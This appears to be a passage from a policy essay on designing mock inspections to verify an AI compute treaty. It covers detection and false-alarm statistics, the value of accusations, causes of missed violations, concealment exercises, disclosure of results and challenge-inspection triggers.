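Suppose the host cheats in ten rounds and the inspectors catch nothing. It would be wrong to conclude that they never will. If their true detection rate is *p*, the chance of missing ten times in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26.

The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%, by the usual 95% standard. The table gives the corresponding limits for other results.

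| Violations detected | Lowest plausible rate | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 26% |
| 0 of 30 | 0% | 9.5% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% | 85% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% | 100% |

Ten cheating rounds at each access level would give the organizers roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a level at which inspectors catch 20% of violations and one at which they catch 80%. To have the same chance of telling 40% from 60%, they would need nearly 100 rounds at each level. No one will stage that many two-day inspections of a data center, so the organizers of a realistic exercise can find large differences between access levels but should not claim to have ranked levels with similar detection rates.

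Measuring the false alarm rate takes even more rounds, because the rate has to be low to be useful. To show that it is below 5%, the organizers need 59 honest rounds with no false accusations.

Using the same people repeatedly weakens the evidence further. If each team plays *m* rounds and *r* is the correlation between results from the same team, *n* rounds count as about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With four teams, five rounds each and a correlation of 0.3, the 20 rounds count as about nine. Adding new teams therefore strengthens the evidence more than adding rounds for existing teams.

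Part of the inspection is quick to repeat. In an afternoon, a team can open 60 racks, some of them misdeclared, and say which are wrong. This measures how well inspectors recognize a misdeclared rack, which is one factor in the detection rate. It doesn't measure whether they would have got past an escort to reach the rack.

### What an accusation is worth

A detection rate is the chance that inspectors will accuse a host that is cheating. A government that receives an accusation wants to know the chance that the accused host is cheating, which depends on how common cheating was to begin with.

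If 100 of 1,000 inspected hosts are cheating, and inspectors detect 60% of the cheats and wrongly accuse 5% of the honest hosts, they will accuse 60 cheats and 45 honest hosts. About 57% of accusations (60 of 105) will therefore be correct. The inspectors will clear 855 honest hosts and 40 cheats, so a host with a clean report still has about a 4.5% chance of being a cheat.

The same inspectors produce very different results when cheating is rarer or more common:

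| Chance of cheating before the inspection | After an accusation | After a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 57% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 92% | 30% |

The last row is close to the conditions in an exercise, where the host cheats in about half the rounds. Organizers could accurately report that 92% of accusations in their exercise were correct, but the figure would badly mislead anyone who applied it to a treaty.

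Governments will disagree about the starting chance of cheating, since it depends on how they view the host. They can still agree on the ratio of the two rates, which is 60 ÷ 5, or 12. An accusation multiplies the odds of cheating by 12, whatever the starting odds. A starting chance of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, which become 12 to 9 after an accusation, the same 57% chance as before.

With the rates from FT-34's lowest access level, 3% detection and 15% false alarms, the ratio is only 0.2. An accusation would *lower* a 10% suspicion to about 2%, and a clean report would raise it to about 11%. The numbers behind the ratio are small, and a treaty should not assume that accused hosts are probably innocent. But an inspection at that level gave a government no reason to believe its own inspectors.

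The ratio is uncertain when the exercise is small. Suppose the inspectors made no false accusations in ten honest rounds. Their actual false-alarm rate could still be 26%. With 60% detection and a 10% starting chance that the host is concealing something, an accusation would then be right only about 20% of the time. If the actual rate is 1%, it would be right 87% of the time. Organizers with money for a few more rounds should probably make them honest ones.

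### Why the inspectors missed it

If the inspectors miss eight of ten violations, the host will blame their training and the inspectors will blame a lack of access. The easiest way to test these explanations is to review the inspectors' notes and photographs. If a photograph shows a false nameplate next to a genuine one in a different typeface, the inspectors had enough access to catch the fake but missed it.

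In the 1967 exercise, inspectors generally had as much time as they wanted, yet they recorded on average only 79% of the information available about the weapons. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that the inspectors' skill had limited them more than their methods had.

If the notes are inconclusive, the organizers can repeat the round with the same hiding place and one change. Each repeat needs a new inspection team, because the previous one already knows the hiding place.

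| Suspected cause | What changes in the rerun | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A team of similar skill gets one level more | The new team finds the violation |
| Skill | Specialists get the same access as the first team | The specialists find it |
| Instruments | A controller hands over the reading that a perfect instrument would give | The team finds it with the correct reading |
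| Rules | The team gets more time, a lower standard of proof or a check in place of each refusal | The team acts on a suspicion it previously had to drop |

One rerun of each kind proves little, for the reasons given above, so the organizers should use the reruns on the hiding places that worked most often. Inspectors might also need both specialists and an open cage to find the chips, in which case neither change would help on its own.

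FT-34's desk review by laboratory specialists was an imperfect rerun of the second kind, because the specialists worked from paper. Each team gave one verdict based only on the data from the field and another that also drew on its members' knowledge of weapon design. At the lowest access level, the teams caught none of the fakes using the field data alone. When they added their own knowledge, they caught 15% but wrongly rejected 4% of the real weapons. Organizers of an AI exercise could also ask for both verdicts, because an engineer who has built clusters will notice that a hall has too much cooling even if no instrument measures it.

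Some failures lie in the treaty itself. Baker and colleagues distinguish whether a host obeys a technical rule from whether the rule prevents the harm it targets. If the concealment team breaks no rule but still trains a dangerous model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the inspectors are right to report compliance, and better access would not have helped.

### From a borrowed hall to a hostile state

A concealment team has perhaps six weeks and must follow rules against certain tricks, while a state can spend years and billions on a violation, build the hiding place into the foundations, and jail employees who talk. Even the plant staff who fooled almost everyone in the 1967 laboratories used methods that the agency described as relatively unsophisticated. FT-34 also left out intentional harassment of inspectors, which a real host might try.

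Successful concealment in the exercise is therefore stronger evidence about a treaty than failed concealment is. If a team with €4,000 got 512 chips past the inspectors, a government could probably do the same under the same rules, but a government might still succeed even if the inspectors caught the team every time. Similarly, details exposed in the exercise would probably be exposed in a real inspection, where a foreign intelligence service could learn more from them than the exercise's specialists did.

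But the exercise also leaves out things that would work against a real violator. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, the three layers that depend on people are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. These can contribute little in a short exercise, where nobody on the concealment team has a reason to defect. Baker and colleagues think the effectiveness of the first two depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal or convincing they are.

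The scoring sheet therefore records how many people had to know. If each of *N* accomplices independently has a chance *q* of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ. With a chance of 0.5% each, 11 accomplices give a 5% risk of exposure a year and 200 give 63%. The true figures are unknown, and a state would pick its most loyal staff, so the formula can't be used to predict a leak, but it does help to compare concealment methods. A method that beat the inspectors but needed 200 people is less worrying than one that needed 11.

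Real inspectors also come back, so a nameplate that fools them for two days might not fool them for years. By the end of August 2025, the OPCW had carried out 3,518 chemical weapons inspections since 1997, or more than 120 a year, according to UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left.

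How much return visits help depends on how the host hides the chips. With 60% detection and 5% false alarms, three clean reports would reduce a 10% suspicion to 0.8% if each visit were an independent test. If a hiding place that works on the first visit works on every visit, the second and third reports add almost nothing, and the suspicion stays near 4.5%. An exercise can test this by sending a different team on a surprise second visit a month later, while the chips are still in place.

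Other differences make inspectors look better in the exercise than they would in a real inspection. Half the rounds contain a violation, so mock inspectors stay alert, whereas a treaty inspector may have seen a hundred honest sites in a row. They can also make a false accusation without consequences, while one made in a real inspection could start a diplomatic crisis. Mock inspectors may also be better qualified. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that of senior engineers on frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million. An AI company might lend such an engineer to the exercise for a week, but a treaty organization would struggle to hire one.

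The results will also age quickly. The Uppsala researchers expect AI capabilities to change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so a detection rate measured on today's servers may be a poor guide to the next generation. The order of the access levels should carry over better than the percentages when the gaps between levels are large. A government that wants a percentage for its own treaty will have to keep running exercises with newer equipment and better-funded concealment teams.

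### The case against holding such exercises

One objection is that a concealment exercise trains people to cheat. FT-34 offers some support for this, since the plant staff fixed the tricks that had failed and the deceptions became more effective as the test went on. A government could run such exercises mainly to improve its own concealment.

A state that wants to practice concealment could do so in secret without inviting any inspectors, so canceling joint exercises would mostly deprive the inspectors of practice. This argument is weaker for a state with little experience of running data centers, which might learn a lot from a published account. The organizers can keep the concealment methods that worked out of the public report. In 1969, the discussion of further ways to cheat the laboratory went into a separate volume from the summary.

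The exercise itself could also leak the secrets it is supposed to protect. The organizers can reduce this risk by using the host's own citizens as inspectors, as the United States did in 1967, or by holding the exercise in a hall with no valuable models. When foreigners do take part, limiting what they measure can be enough. In July 1989, American scientists aboard a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea recorded the full radiation spectrum of a nuclear warhead for about 20 minutes from 70 centimeters away. Cliff and colleagues report that most analysts think this revealed no sensitive design information. The leader of the American team believed that the two sides had agreed on a single measurement because a series from different distances might have exposed the warhead's internal layout.

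In the same episode, the American government discouraged its scientists from going because it feared a precedent that would bring Soviet inspectors aboard American warships. An AI company might likewise refuse to lend a hall in case regulators later demanded the same access everywhere. A written statement that the exercise creates no right of access would help only partly, since everyone would still know that access had been possible.

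The hardest objection to answer, which follows from Daley's account of the test-ban talks, is that a treaty's opponents will quote a poor detection rate and leave out the budget, the access level and the margin of error. Supporters can misuse numbers too, by matching skilled inspectors against a weak concealment team and publicizing the result.

Agreeing on the threat in advance, as Daley proposes, limits both abuses, especially if officials also commit to the detection rate they need. They can also let a skeptic of the treaty choose part of the concealment team. Neither step will stop a determined campaign, but governments have never set their verification standards by measurement alone. As Cliff and colleagues point out, the American-Russian nuclear treaty of 1991 had elaborate verification, the one signed in 2002 had none, and the one signed in 2010 had strict verification again. A poor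 score is unlikely to prevent a treaty that both sides badly want, and hiding the score would leave them relying on inspections that don't work.

### Who should see the results

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency distributed about 60 copies of its summary of FT-34 to its own offices, the armed services, the Atomic Energy Commission, the intelligence agencies, the State Department and the White House. The distribution list includes no member of Congress. Some two decades after the test, the agency largely declassified the report in response to a freedom-of-information request, and the Princeton physicist von Hippel (1990) summarized it in *The 1969 ACDA Study on Warhead Development*. The Black Sea measurements became public much faster, but only because the participants wrote them up in journals, as no government ever published a full official account.

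Neither is a good model for AI, where results may be out of date within two years. A better arrangement would give different readers different parts of the results. The public and legislators would get the number of rounds, the detections and false alarms at each access level, the margins of error, the concealment team's budget and the list of forbidden tricks. The people who write the access rules and train the inspectors would also get every hiding place and how long it worked. The host would keep the list of exposed secrets and share only a count and a general description.

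The organizers could publish some of the hiding places later. Security researchers often give a manufacturer time to repair a flaw before they publish it, and the organizers could do the same, with a fixed date so that nobody can postpone publication forever. If two rival states hold the exercise together, both inspection teams should get the full list of hiding places at the same time. Otherwise the host would have a tested method of cheating unknown to the other side.

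### Inspections that nobody requests

All of these scores apply only if an inspection takes place. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that governments have historically not used challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected state, because none is willing to make the accusation.

International organizations can't fill this gap under the existing rules. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues counted 13 challenge procedures in the Uppsala treaty data, nine of them conducted by international bodies. But a body that conducts inspections can't necessarily order them. OPCW (2025) told the governments on its Executive Council that its secretariat cannot initiate any investigation and can only respond to requests. Those governments' review conferences have repeatedly asked the secretariat to stay prepared, according to a note on its readiness for challenge inspections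 (OPCW, 2025).

In April 2018, a US-led coalition bombed sites in Syria a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead.

A reluctance to accuse weakens deterrence as much as a poor detection rate does. If inspectors would detect 60% of violations but governments request an inspection in only one in five suspicious cases, a cheating host has a 12% chance of being caught. Under Cankaya's deterrence rule, that risk deters the host only if it would lose, if exposed, more than about eight times what it hopes to gain. If an inspection were certain, a loss of twice the gain would be more than enough.

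The Uppsala researchers propose automatic triggers, so that an anomaly in the monitoring data would prompt an inspection without anyone having to make an accusation. Such a trigger would sometimes raise false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sites are cheating, and the trigger flags 80% of them along with 5% of the honest ones. Inspectors would then visit about 58 sites, of which eight are cheating. The chance that a visited site is cheating would rise from 1% to 14%, and an accusation by the inspectors would be right about 66% of the time instead of 11%, provided that the same innocent oddity doesn't set off the trigger and also mislead the inspectors. About 50 of these intrusive visits would be to honest hosts, whose governments would have had to accept the system in advance.

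A mock inspection can start with the decision to request one. Before the inspectors travel, the control team gives officials playing several governments a file of ambiguous evidence and a list of alliances and trade interests, and asks whether any of them will request an inspection. Other groups of officials get the same file with the suspected state changed from a rival to an ally. The organizers can then multiply the share of cheating cases in which at least one government requests an inspection by the inspectors' detection rate, and publish the product alongside the detection rate.
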